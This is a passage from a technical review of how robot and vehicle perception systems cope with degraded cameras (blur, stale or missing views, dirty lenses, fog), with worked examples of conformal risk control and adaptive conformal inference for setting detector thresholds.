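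The simulated test was thus too mild to reveal how much the policy needed repair. The dim-room result is also the best evidence for ACO-MoE, which coped with frames that were probably darker than those it had seen in training. Fang and colleagues added noise to the camera streams in software, though, so the evidence is not purely physical.

The blur result is weaker evidence about real cameras. The software smeared each 224-pixel-wide frame along a line about 45 pixels long, using the same formula in training and testing. In real motion blur, near objects usually smear more than distant ones, so one formula cannot describe the whole frame.

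Fang and colleagues also tested simulated robots while the type of image damage changed every five steps on average. The damage cut the average score from 769 to 562, and ACO-MoE raised it to 730. Some of this gain comes from removing the background, which ACO-MoE does in the simulations but not on the real arm. The simulated controller had learned from images without backgrounds, so even an undamaged full image differed from those it was trained on. Under motion blur alone, ACO-MoE raised the score only from 557 to 569.

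Nobody has yet tested the system with dirt on the real arm's lenses. The closest test covered part of the image with a simulated patch, a type of damage missing from the training data. The system's average score in that test was 646.

### Old images and missing views

A camera may also freeze, lag or stop sending images. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models on simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. Each model normally uses an outside camera and a wrist camera. The researchers either made one camera's images stale, by delaying, freezing or replaying them, or removed one view. The table gives success rates for three of the models.

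| Model | Both views normal | Outside view stale | Outside view missing | Wrist view stale | Wrist view missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 21.4% | 43.3% | 19.7% | 2.2% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 55.8% | 40.6% | 13.3% | 1.4% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 10.0% | 0.9% | 23.3% | 35.0% |

For π0.5, a stale image from the outside camera was worse than no image, and the same was true of LaWAM's wrist camera. A stale image can be sharp, so a monitor that measures blur or contrast will not flag it. Comparing the image's time stamp with the current time takes little compute and would catch delays, provided the camera attaches the stamp when it records the frame.

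The researchers repeated some of the tests on a real arm, ten times each. When they replaced the outside view with a black frame, π0.5's successes fell from ten to none at picking up and placing an object, and from ten to one at a simpler moving task. When they delayed the view by one planning cycle instead, π0.5 succeeded twice at the first task and all ten times at the second. The delay a robot can tolerate therefore depends on the task.

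### Predicting a lost view and withdrawing the prediction

*Learning to Act Under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes MINT, a method for handling a lost camera. MINT trains the policy to work without some of its views and also gives it predicted images for as long as those seem reliable.

MINT was trained with one or more views hidden in about 40% of cases. It weighs the parts of its input by a mechanism called attention and sets the weight of a missing view to exactly zero, so nothing in that view can affect the action. The same approach might let a car exclude a muddy region of an image, so that the mud could not change the output for the rest of the image.

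MINT's prediction method depends on which views are lost. If the wrist view is lost, or all cameras fail, MINT uses optical flow, which measures how each part of the picture moved between the last two frames, and continues that movement. If only outside views are lost, it uses a world model, a network that predicts future images from past ones and the robot's commands. The world model also predicts the wrist view, which MINT can compare with the real image from the working wrist camera.

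| Method | Check | MINT withdraws the prediction if |
|---|---|---|
| Optical flow (wrist) | Confidence in the shifted image | it is below 0.05 |
| Optical flow (wrist) | Movement since the loss | it exceeds 15 cm or 0.70 radians |
| World model | Difference between predicted and real wrist view | it exceeds 0.20 |
| World model | Visual change | it exceeds 0.35, or is below 0.002 while the robot moves |
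| World model | Share of inputs unlike the training data | it exceeds 0.35 |
| World model | Length of the prediction | it reaches 64 steps (3.2 seconds) |

After one failed check, MINT withdraws the outside views for the rest of the episode. If the wrist difference is 0.08, 0.14, 0.23 and 0.15 in four successive predictions, MINT withdraws the views at 0.23 and does not restore them at 0.15. This is sensible because the world model builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so a good match after a bad one may be luck. The policy then continues with the view marked as missing, a situation that was included in its training.

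A correct wrist prediction does not prove that the outside prediction is correct, because the wrist camera may not see the object that the outside camera has lost. The optical-flow checks begin only after 64 steps, so a fast arm can exceed the 15-centimetre limit long before MINT measures the distance.

Jiang and colleagues tested MINT in 900 simulated kitchen scenes. They cut off the wrist view, the outside views or all cameras after 30%, 45% or 60% of the time the policy normally needed. The score is the average of ten success rates. One is the share of scenes the policy solved with all cameras, and the other nine are the shares of those scenes it still solved under each interruption. MINT raised the score from 0.246 to 0.462 for the policy GR00T N1.5 and from 0.257 to 0.349 for π0.5.

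Most of the gain came from the missing-view training. With that training but no predicted images, GR00T N1.5 scored 0.438, and prediction added only 0.024. Prediction helped most when the outside cameras failed early, raising the share of scenes still solved from 0.405 to 0.504. When they failed at 60% of the normal time, the share was slightly lower with prediction (0.591) than without it (0.605). Each world-model prediction also takes about 40 times as much computation as one policy decision, so the training alone may be the better choice for a robot with little computing power.

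When every camera failed at 60% of the normal task time, GR00T N1.5 with MINT still solved 37% of the scenes. It opened the head of a kitchen mixer in all 34 scenes where it could do so with working cameras. Some tasks need little vision once the hand is in place. But the score counts only finished tasks, so it gives no credit for stopping, which would often be the better fallback for an arm that has lost its cameras near people.

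In four tabletop tasks on a real robot, MINT did better than the original GR00T N1.5 in every condition with missing cameras. Each result comes from ten trials per task.

### Dirty lenses in an airway and on the Moon

Some machines have to keep working with a dirty lens because nobody can reach it. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Short Term Agents for Pure-Vision Bronchoscopy Robotic Autonomy*, tested a robot that steers a thin camera through the lung's airways. The robot compares the live image with views computed from an earlier CT scan and moves until they match. The researchers smeared glycerol on the lens and sent the robot along five routes through a model of human airways.

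It completed four of the five and failed in the right upper lobe, where the branches are complicated. It needed 419 control actions on average, compared with 270 with a clean lens. The extra actions were mostly hesitation and small back-and-forth corrections. At the end of its routes, the view matched the human expert's almost as closely as with a clean lens (0.874 against 0.878 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1).

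The robot could succeed with such poor images because it got feedback on its movements. A wrong movement changes the view, and the robot can correct it when it next compares the view with the scan. This works only if a wrong movement does little harm before it is corrected, which is more likely with a slow instrument in a plastic airway than with a car. In living tissue, making 55% more movements might also mean touching the airway wall more.

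The robot took less time with the dirty lens (386 seconds) than with the clean one (433 seconds), because in the clean runs it waited longer for answers from a large language model over the network. The number of actions would have been a better sign of difficulty than total time, and a robot can count its actions without an additional sensor. The system also failed in some trials with lungs taken from pigs, where fouling on the lens or bubbles hid the airway.

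Huang and Gao (2026), in *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, simulated a rover that has to drive to a landing module without hitting boulders, craters, astronauts or other rovers. They compared two ways of planning its path. The conventional pipeline labels the objects in the image, estimates distances, maps the hazards and plans a path on that map. The alternative, a single learned policy, turns images directly into a path. Neither the pipeline's labelling network nor the learned policy was trained on dusty images.

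The pipeline's labelling network already made substantial errors when simulated dust had an average opacity of 10%. These errors spread to later stages, and false hazards on the map sometimes stopped the rover entirely. At 50% opacity the pipeline's rover hit a hazard in 65 of 100 runs, compared with 42 for the learned policy. The learned policy docked more often in five of the six conditions with dust or optical effects such as lens flare.

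That makes the learned policy the more robust of the two, but 42 collisions in 100 runs would be unacceptable for a rover working near astronauts. Huang and Gao suggest training the policy to stop when the view is too uncertain. Its failures are also difficult to trace, whereas an engineer can find errors in the conventional pipeline by inspecting its labels and map.

### When repair invents detail

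A repair network fills a gap with whatever was usual in its training images. Suppose mud covers a patch of road, and in nine out of ten similar training images the patch was empty, with a brightness of 100. In the tenth, a pedestrian's dark coat gave it a brightness of 40. The network's average error is 0.1 × 60 = 6 if it outputs 100, and 0.9 × 60 = 54 if it outputs 40. A network trained to minimise the average error, as ACO-MoE mainly is, therefore fills the patch with empty road every time.

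A repaired image can be more dangerous than a muddy one because it looks complete, so a runtime monitor that examines it can't detect that part of the scene was hidden. The soiling detector should therefore examine the original image, and the policy should receive a map of the filled-in areas. Uřičář and colleagues propose repair for transparent soiling, where part of the scene still shows. They also trained a network to remove dirt from images and found this much harder than adding it, because the network has to generate structures that fit the surroundings.

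Invented images also get worse the longer a robot relies on them. *LIBERO-VPro* gave LingBot-VA one real observation and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8% overall, and from 98% to 22% on the group of longest tasks. MINT guards against this drift by limiting world-model predictions to 3.2 seconds.

One way to look for harmful invention is to compare the actions a policy chooses from the clean, damaged and repaired versions of a frame. Fang and colleagues did this for all seven types of damage, and repair always brought the actions closer to those for the clean frame. For noise and low light, however, the actions chosen from the repaired frames were slightly further from the human demonstrator's than those chosen from the damaged ones. The differences were at most 0.1 degrees, so they may not matter, but sharper images do not guarantee better actions.

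This comparison needs a clean version of each frame, which is easy to get when software adds the damage. For real dirt, researchers can mount two cameras side by side and soil only one. Das and colleagues mention an earlier project that did this by dripping water on one of the two lenses.

Success rates alone can mislead, because a robot may succeed by repeating trained movements without relying on what the camera shows. In the *LIBERO-VPro* tests, the six models still succeeded in 81% to 93% of trials on average when the researchers masked part or all of the target object. When another object stood in the target's usual place, success fell to between 4% and 22%, although the images were undamaged. A repair network that always drew the cube in its usual place could therefore score very well in ordinary trials. A better test would move or remove the cube before damaging the image, then check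 whether the repaired image shows the change.

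## Setting an object detector's threshold for the weather

Engineers who cannot clean the image or retrain the model can still change which detections the car acts on. Taylor and colleagues do this with YOLOv8x, a widely used object detector trained on the everyday photographs in the COCO dataset. They change only the rule that decides which detections to keep.

The tests use two collections of road images. DAWN contains real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and blowing sand, 889 of them with clean labels. BDD100K is much larger and includes night scenes. The detector can output up to 300 boxes per image, with confidence scores as low as 0.001, but by default its software discards every box that scores below 0.25. The default threshold may therefore remove the boxes around many real objects in bad weather.

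### From a miss budget to a threshold

The rank method in the first section treated each pedestrian as a separate case. A road image usually contains several objects, so Taylor and colleagues compute a loss for each image. The loss is the share of labelled objects that have no matching box scoring at or above the threshold. If an image contains five cars and the detector finds four, the loss is 0.2. A matching box must overlap the labelled one enough and belong to the same broad group (vehicle, two-wheeler or person), so mistaking a car for a truck does not count as a miss.

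Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, showed how to turn such losses into a threshold. Engineers first choose a miss budget α, the share of objects that the detector may miss on average. They run the detector on n labelled calibration images and calculate R, the mean loss, at every possible threshold. Then they choose the highest threshold for which

nR/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

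With 99 images and a budget of 20%, this becomes (99R + 1)/100 ≤ 0.2, so R can be at most 19/99, or about 0.192. The next table applies the rule to invented measurements.

| Threshold | Mean loss R on 99 images | (99R + 1)/100 | Within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.310 | 0.317 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.240 | 0.248 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.195 | 0.203 | No |
| 0.22 | 0.190 | 0.198 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.159 | Yes |

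The rule gives a threshold of 0.22. At 0.25 the detector missed 19.5% of the objects, which is under 20% but not far enough under to satisfy the rule. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next image as one in which the detector misses every object. It has less effect as the calibration set grows, and with 999 images R could be as high as 0.199.

If every image contained exactly one object, the detector could miss at most 19 of the 99 objects, so the threshold would be the 20th-lowest score. The rank method gives the same threshold for a 20% miss rate.

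### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose we already knew the loss on the hundredth image, which the car is about to record. We could then find the highest threshold at which the mean loss over all hundred images is at most 0.2. This ideal threshold depends on which hundred images there are, but not on their order. If the images are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the hundred, so its expected loss at the ideal threshold is also at most 0.2.

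The engineers don't know the hundredth loss, so they assume it is 1, the worst possible value. Any threshold that meets the budget under this assumption also meets it with the true loss, so the threshold they choose is never higher than the ideal one. Lowering a threshold can only add boxes, which can't increase the loss, so the expected loss stays within 0.2.

The argument requires exchangeability and a loss that has a known maximum and cannot rise as the threshold falls. Taylor and colleagues' loss meets both conditions on the loss. They match boxes to objects in order of score, so the low-scoring boxes that a lower threshold adds cannot undo earlier matches.

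A loss that also counted false alarms would break the second condition, because lowering the threshold adds false alarms. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some losses that break this condition, the method's expected loss is close to the maximum whatever the budget. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof of the guarantee into two parts. The first uses the condition to show that the chosen setting is stable when one more case is added to the data, and the second derives the guarantee from that stability.

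*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each threshold with the worst loss at that threshold or any lower one. This restores the guarantee and works well if the original loss is already close to monotone. It would not help much with false alarms, because they are most numerous at the lowest threshold and would make the repaired loss high at every threshold.

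The theorem also requires every image's loss to be within the budget at the lowest threshold. Real detectors violate this condition, because an image whose only pedestrian never gets a box has a loss of 1 at any threshold. The proof uses the condition only to ensure that some threshold keeps the mean loss over all n + 1 images within the budget, so the violation matters most when the detector's mean loss at its lowest threshold is already close to the budget.

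The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets as well as over new images. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 calibration images for a model that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so rates of 11% were not unusual. A car maker calibrates once and cannot tell from the guarantee whether its own calibration set will lead to a miss rate above the limit.

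### Counting boxes and finding objects

Taylor and colleagues built on SeqCRC, a method for object detectors introduced in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025). SeqCRC first sets a confidence threshold and removes the boxes below it. It then adds a margin around each remaining box and lists the possible classes, so that the enlarged boxes contain the objects and the lists contain the right classes at stated rates. The later steps cannot recover an object whose box the first step removed, so they need a larger error budget than the first.

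For the first step, Andéol and colleagues mainly use losses that compare the number of boxes with the number of objects. If the detector draws three boxes around trees in an image with three pedestrians, the loss is zero. This makes some sense within SeqCRC, where the second step checks positions, but it would be a poor safety measure alone. Taylor and colleagues use only the first step and require a matching box for each object, so their budget limits the objects that go undetected.

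Before changing the method, they reproduced SeqCRC on COCO with 2,500 calibration images and 2,500 test images. The first step kept 11.53 boxes per image, close to the original 11.71, and the overall error stayed within its 10% budget in all four configurations they ran. But the margins were very different. In one configuration the boxes had to grow by a factor of 1.30, compared with 3.87 in the original.

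Taylor and colleagues traced this to code that misplaces boxes when it processes several images of different sizes together. The detector's average precision was 45.1 when the code processed one image at a time and 10.7 when it processed eight. Rerunning one configuration on 300 test images in batches of eight raised the growth factor from 1.24 to 4.70, near the published 4.54. If they are right about the cause, the original experiment met its error budget despite badly misplaced boxes, because the calibration enlarged them enough to compensate. A conformal guarantee can therefore hold even when the model has a serious fault, so engineers have to check how much the calibration enlarges the boxes as well as whether the guarantee holds.

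### Fog, night and the price in false alarms

Taylor and colleagues set a limit of 20% on the miss rate. For each weather condition, they repeatedly split the images in half at random, calibrated the threshold on one half and measured misses on the other.

| Test condition | Calibration | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One threshold for all weather | 25.1% | Not stated |
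| DAWN, each condition | Separate threshold | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | Threshold from clear days | 28% to 36% | Not stated |
| BDD100K, night | Separate thresholds | Within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The single threshold exceeded the budget in fog in 98% of 200 splits. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers only the average over the whole mix. Better results in other conditions can offset worse results in fog, but they don't help a driver in fog. Fog accounts for 256 of the 889 DAWN images, so if the detector missed 25.1% of objects there and 20% overall, it missed about 18% in the other conditions.

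The separate thresholds missed about as much as the formula allows. Half of each DAWN condition is roughly 93 to 128 images, for which R may be at most 0.191 to 0.194. The method was therefore little stricter than it had to be, at least when calibration and test images came from the same collection.

The night results also met the budget, but a car could hardly use them, because its planner cannot brake for each of 117 false boxes in an image. Most of the difficulty comes from objects that never get a box, which make up 11% to 18% of all objects even at a score threshold of 0.001. Where the detector never finds 18%, a 20% budget lets the threshold lose only another 2% of the objects. The threshold must then keep nearly every real box, including those that score no higher than hundreds of patches of background.

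Suppose a night image contains ten objects, and a lower threshold cuts misses from 36% to 20% but produces 117 false alarms. The car finds 1.6 more objects per image, with about 73 false alarms for each. This rough estimate combines the worst figures from the night conditions and does not subtract the false alarms at the old threshold. Conformal risk control lowers the threshold to meet its target for misses however many false alarms result, because its formula contains no term for them.

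Detectors in other fields can also produce many false alarms when they have to meet a detection target. Taylor and colleagues mention a system for finding nodules in lung scans that produced 2.25 false alarms per scan when it met its target for nodules that at least three radiologists had marked. For the nodules that radiologists agreed on least, meeting the target meant 118 false alarms per scan.

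### Borrowing calibration images from other weather

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of weather requires labelled images of each kind, and fog may be rare. Suppose engineers have 99 calibration images, 79 clear and 20 foggy, and a car using the detector is now in fog. They can set the threshold using all the images, only the foggy ones, or a weighted mixture.

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each calibration image a weight between 0 and 1, so that images resembling the present conditions count for more. The total weight W replaces n in the formula, and a weighted mean replaces R. The guaranteed miss rate becomes α plus a penalty. To calculate the penalty, divide each image's weight by W + 1, multiply by a distance, and add up the results. The distance is 0 if swapping that image with the new one would leave the joint probabilities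 unchanged, and 1 if the swap would always be recognisable.

The table assumes a distance of 0 for foggy images and 1 for clear ones, with a budget of 20%.

| Weight of a clear image | Weight of a foggy image | Allowed mean loss | Guaranteed miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.192 | At most 99% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.167 | At most 36% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.160 | At most 20% |

With equal weights, the guarantee in fog is almost worthless because it only limits the miss rate to 99%, although the actual rate may be much lower. Using only the foggy images restores the 20% guarantee but leaves fewer images, so the formula requires a lower loss on them. Giving the clear images a small weight relaxes this requirement slightly but makes the guarantee much weaker.

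Nobody knows the true distances, so engineers choose the weights by judgement. Farinhas and colleagues tested one choice on an artificial series of 2,000 cases in which the relation between inputs and labels changed abruptly twice. A case 100 steps old counted 37% as much as the newest. With a budget of 20% for missed labels, ordinary conformal risk control missed 24.6% on average, and the weighted version missed 19.6%. When the relation changed gradually, the rates were 22.5% and 18.2%.

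Those results depend on learning the correct labels of recent cases. No one labels the images a car has just recorded in fog, so weighting images by age would not help much. Weighting them by their similarity to the current image, for example in contrast, might help. Farinhas and colleagues gave more weight to similar earlier questions put to a search system. The error rate stayed at the intended 30%, and the average number of candidate answers fell from 24.6 to 23.0.

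Exact weights are possible if the images change but the relation between an image and its labels stays the same. Angelopoulos and colleagues weight each calibration image by how common such images are now, divided by how common they were in the calibration data. If 5 of 100 calibration images were foggy and every image on the current drive is foggy, each foggy calibration image would get a weight of 20 and each clear one a weight of 0. The guarantee still holds, but the threshold then depends on only five images, and their mean loss must be at most 4%. Weighting does not work if the calibration data contains no foggy images.

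Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, analyse the version with a separate threshold for each group and prove that each group's average loss stays within its own budget. They also show that, with a maximum loss of 1, a group with budget α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, which is 4 for a 20% budget and 19 for 5%. With fewer, the formula always selects its most permissive setting. No fixed rule that relies only on the group's own data and gives the same guarantee can avoid this, even if the detector missed nothing in the calibration images.

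Groups can also overlap, as on a rainy night. Setting a separate threshold for every combination would soon leave some with hardly any images, since five overlapping conditions can form 32 combinations. Aldirawi and Guo instead calibrate a threshold for each original group and keep anything that passes the threshold for at least one group that applies. On a rainy night, a detector would therefore use the lower of the night and rain thresholds. This produces more false alarms, but keeps missed objects within budget for night images as a whole and for rain images as a whole. The budget may not hold for rainy nights alone.

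*Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (2024) lets the threshold vary with features of the input, which can include group membership. Taylor and colleagues report that in a test on polyps, this method found 90.6% of the polyp area, against a target of 90%. Compared with a single threshold, it raised the share of marked pixels that were correct from 39.5% to 45.7%. Like separate thresholds, it needs the calibration and new images to be exchangeable, so it can adapt to fog only if the calibration data contain fog.

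### Choosing the price of a miss

Taylor and colleagues also propose a rule that starts from the price. A user chooses λ, the number of false alarms worth accepting to avoid one miss. Let p be the probability that a box contains a real object. As in the example of the flooded lane, the rule compares two expected costs, here 1 − p for keeping the box and λp for dropping it. The system should keep the box when 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

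p ≥ 1/(1 + λ).

For λ = 4 the cut-off is 0.2.

| Probability that the box is real | Cost of keeping it | Cost of dropping it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 3.60 | Keep |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 1.40 | Keep |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Keep (a tie) |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.60 | Drop |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | Drop |

A higher λ lowers the cut-off, to about 1% for λ = 100. If the user sets λ to 4, the rule would never accept 73 false alarms to detect one more object. But the rule puts no limit on misses. In thick fog, real objects may all have low probabilities, and the system would then drop most of them because they fall below the cut-off.

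The choice between a miss budget and a fixed trade-off between misses and false alarms depends on how the car responds to a detection. A fixed trade-off suits a response whose drawbacks hardly change with the weather, such as slowing down slightly. A miss budget suits a function that is only worth running if it finds a minimum share of pedestrians. If meeting that budget takes 117 false alarms per image, the car should probably slow down or hand over to a fallback.

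The rule works only if p is accurate. In the simpler version, Taylor and colleagues find one score threshold for each λ by counting misses and false alarms in 21,831 labelled BDD100K images. In the other version, a second model estimates p for each box from 68 measurements, including the box's size and position, its overlap with stronger boxes and some of the detector's internal outputs. Two boxes with the same score can then get different probabilities, for example if one overlaps a stronger box and is probably a duplicate.

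Summing 1 − p over the boxes the system keeps estimates the number of false alarms in an image, without needing labels. For the three boxes it keeps in the table, the estimate is 0.10 + 0.65 + 0.80 = 1.55. A runtime monitor could track this number. No similar sum can estimate all the misses, because an object without a box has no p to add.

### What Taylor and colleagues have tested so far

The experiment on separate thresholds for a miss budget is finished, but much of the work on λ is still only planned. This table gives costs relative to the alternative named in each row, so a value below 1 is an improvement.

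| Part of the method | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate price-based thresholds for each weather, against one for all | Done | 0.98 to 1.03 |
| Adding the detector's internal outputs to the second model, against context alone | Done | 0.972 on BDD100K, 0.995 on DAWN |
| Full comparison of the per-box rule with one threshold | Planned | None yet |
| Miss budget for each weather on top of λ | Planned | None yet |
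| Correcting the probabilities in fog | Planned | None yet |

In the first row, separate thresholds for each weather condition brought no real gain, although they were essential for meeting the limit on misses. The threshold that best balances misses against false alarms depends on how likely a box with a given score is to be real. If that likelihood stays much the same in bad weather, so does the threshold, even though the detector finds fewer objects. Meeting a limit on misses requires a lower threshold in bad weather to make up for those lost objects.

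Tests by Mahin and colleagues provide some support for this explanation. The calibration error of their three YOLO detectors stayed below 0.03 in clear weather, fog, rain, snow and darkness. These detectors were other versions of YOLO, trained on clear road scenes, so they are only partly comparable to Taylor and colleagues' detector.

Choosing the best threshold for each BDD100K image in hindsight beats using one threshold for all images, but Taylor and colleagues attribute 87% to 91% of that advantage to chance. They also tried to predict a good threshold for each image from its pixels, from the pattern of confidence scores and from the detector's internal features. All three methods failed tests whose criteria the researchers had fixed in advance.

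The second model's probabilities were very accurate on BDD100K, with a calibration error of 0.11 percentage points, but they were too low in DAWN's fog. For λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1%, but 17% of the foggy boxes near it were real. Keeping such a box has an expected loss of 0.83, and dropping it has an expected loss of 1.70. The system therefore drops some boxes just below the cut-off that it should keep, which makes the car less cautious in fog. Taylor and colleagues plan to correct the probabilities separately for each condition, but the system would then need information about the weather, which the per-box rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

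The planned miss budget would apply conformal risk control to λ itself. Raising λ never increases misses, so the earlier proof still applies. For each condition, engineers would find the lowest λ that meets the budget. The car would use the higher of that value and the user's own, so the user could make the detector more cautious than the budget requires but not less. There could again be a great many false alarms, because at night the budget might require a λ far above the user's.

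### Recalibration repairs confidence, not sight

Another response to fog is to correct the detector's confidence scores. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) tried this with isotonic regression in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. The method replaces each score with the quality observed for boxes with similar scores, and a higher original score never gets a lower corrected value. They fitted the correction on clear street scenes from the Cityscapes collection and tested it on similar scenes with synthetic fog.

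| Measure (lower is better) | Fog, uncorrected | Fog, corrected | Clear, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 18.5 | 10.0 | 9.0 |
| Detection error | 69.4 | 69.5 | 56.8 |

The calibration error here is the gap between a box's confidence and how well the box overlaps the object. The detection error combines misses, false alarms and badly placed boxes. The correction made confidence almost as accurate in fog as in clear weather, but detection remained as poor as before. Detection could hardly have improved, because isotonic regression keeps the boxes in the same order. If a patch of background scores higher than a pedestrian before the correction, it still does afterwards, unless the two become tied.

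For the same reason, this correction doesn't change which boxes are kept under a miss budget. If it raised every score of 0.22 to 0.40 and left all the scores in the same order, conformal calibration would choose a threshold of 0.40 instead of 0.22 and keep the same boxes. A correction can help a price-based rule, because that rule uses the actual probability. The per-box model can also help, because it can change the order of the scores.

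The correction was fitted on clear images but still worked in synthetic fog, unlike the temperature scaling described in the first section, which made EVA's confidence worse. It may not work for other changes. When Kuzucu and colleagues tested a detector on everyday photographs, its calibration error was 12.8 without correction and 1.3 with a correction fitted on photographs from the same collection. A correction fitted on a different collection raised the error to 14.2.

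A detector can also be well calibrated and still miss many objects. For YOLO11m, one of the detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested, the calibration error fell from 0.021 on clear days to 0.014 at night. The share of its "person" boxes that were correct was almost the same, at 75% by day and 74% at night, but the share of people it found fell from 55% to 36%. Monitoring calibration error alone would not reveal that a car using this detector was missing more people at night.

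Retraining can change how a detector ranks its boxes as well as the scores it gives them. In the drone experiment from the first section, Levy Birkental and colleagues found that the detector trained only on clear images had no confident correct detections from about the fourth fog level onward. The one trained partly on fog still scored many correct detections near 0.8 at every level. Its false detections also made up a smaller share of the total from the second level onward, so a threshold chosen for that model would probably produce fewer false alarms.

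### Knowing that it is foggy

To use Taylor and colleagues' separate thresholds, the car must detect which condition it is in. A clock and a light sensor can identify night fairly well, but fog is harder. Their camera-only weather estimators did not isolate fog, the condition in which the single threshold failed.

An imperfect estimator could still define the groups. Engineers could calibrate one threshold on all the images the estimator labels as fog, whatever the real weather. The budget would hold for images with that label, because Aldirawi and Guo's proof works for any fixed way of sorting the cases, but it would not necessarily hold for images taken in real fog. If the estimator put half the foggy images in the "clear" group, their misses would again be hidden in that group's average.

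When the estimator cannot distinguish between two conditions, the car could use the lower of their two thresholds. It would then miss no more objects than with the correct threshold, provided the correct condition is one of the two. But with the figures above, treating an ambiguous day scene as night might add dozens of false alarms per image, so this is practical only when the thresholds are close.

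Even a correct weather label may be too coarse. Three of the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested lost no average precision in their test collection's fog, and the other two lost at most 3%. That fog was evidently milder for detectors than DAWN's, though the two studies used different models and measures. With a threshold calibrated on light fog, a detector could miss far too many objects in dense fog, even though both collections use the same label. Grouping images by measured visibility would be more precise, but would require enough labelled images for each visibility range.

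Another approach is to update the threshold using feedback on the detector's errors as they occur, without identifying the weather. This works only if there is a way to find those errors, including missed objects.

The objects that never get a box also determine the lowest target miss rate that conformal risk control can meet. With 18% of objects undetected and 100 calibration images, that rate is (18 + 1)/101, or 18.8%. No threshold can meet a 10% target, so the system should report this or switch to a fallback. Only a different detector or a better image could lower the limit. Taylor and colleagues plan to compare the detector with a smaller version and to test it at half the image resolution, which may show how much of the limit comes from the model and how much from the image.

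## Controllers that grow more cautious after errors

The thresholds in the previous section came from images that engineers had labelled in advance, and the car had to know the weather to pick the right threshold. Other methods need no model of the weather. The system keeps one number that sets how cautious it is, checks the outcome of each decision, and adjusts the number slightly in response. Fog, dirt and darkness need no separate treatment if the system finds out about the errors they cause. Unlike retraining, these methods leave the model unchanged.

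### Adaptive conformal inference

A prediction set is a list or range of answers that should include the right one at a stated rate. Suppose a model estimates the distance to the car ahead, and engineers know how far off it was in 100 earlier cases. They sort these errors from smallest to largest, and the 90th is 2 metres. For a new estimate of 30 metres, the set runs from 28 to 32 metres. If the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the true distance lies outside the set about one time in ten.

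In fog the estimates get worse, so this range is too narrow. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the target error rate α fixed but build each set with a changing setting α(t). After each case they look up whether the true answer was outside the set, in which case error(t) is 1, or inside it, in which case error(t) is 0. The next setting is

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − error(t)),

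where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and a current setting of 0.1, an error gives 0.1 + 0.05 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.055. A success gives 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.105.

A smaller setting gives a wider set, because the set must be wide enough to have covered a share 1 − α(t) of the old cases. At 0.055 that share is 94.5%, so the range uses the 95th error instead of the 90th. If that error is 3.1 metres, the range widens to 26.9–33.1 metres. At 0.105 the range still uses the 90th error, and moves to the 89th only after a second success. Nine successes undo one error, so the setting stays level when one case in ten is an error.

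### Why the error rate approaches the target

When the setting is below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so the next case cannot be an error and the setting rises. When the setting is above 1, the set is empty, so the next case is always an error and the setting falls. Since no step is larger than γ, the setting stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

After T cases, the setting equals its starting value plus γ times the difference between αT and the number of errors. Rearranging gives

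number of errors − αT = (α(1) − α(T+1))/γ.

The right-hand side stays bounded however large T is. In the example, the setting starts at 0.1 and never falls below −0.05, so the number of errors can exceed a tenth of the cases by at most 0.15/0.05 = 3. This bound follows from arithmetic alone, with no assumption about the data, so it holds for any sequence of weather, even without exchangeability.

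*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one, because it holds only on average over the stream of cases. Useless answers can satisfy it. A system whose range included every distance nine times and no distance the tenth time would have an error rate of exactly 10%. The method also narrows the ranges if the model does better than expected in clear weather, until one in ten fails, so engineers who want fewer errors on clear days have to set a lower target.

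Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 90% coverage and a step size of 0.005. They plotted four stocks for which a fixed setting had clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where it failed during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive setting, coverage over two-year windows stayed within the variation expected from chance alone, and the method did well on all 12 stocks. But every prediction could be checked against the stock's actual volatility the next day, and a car rarely gets such complete feedback.

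### Adjusting the decision itself

A prediction set can widen because of an error that has no bearing on the decision. If a robot mispredicts someone on the far side of a square, the sets around everyone else may grow as well and block its path. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, avoid this by adjusting the decision directly. Their setting λ(t) controls how aggressively the system acts, and ℓ(t) is a loss between 0 and 1 that it observes afterwards. The update is

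λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η(ε − ℓ(t)),

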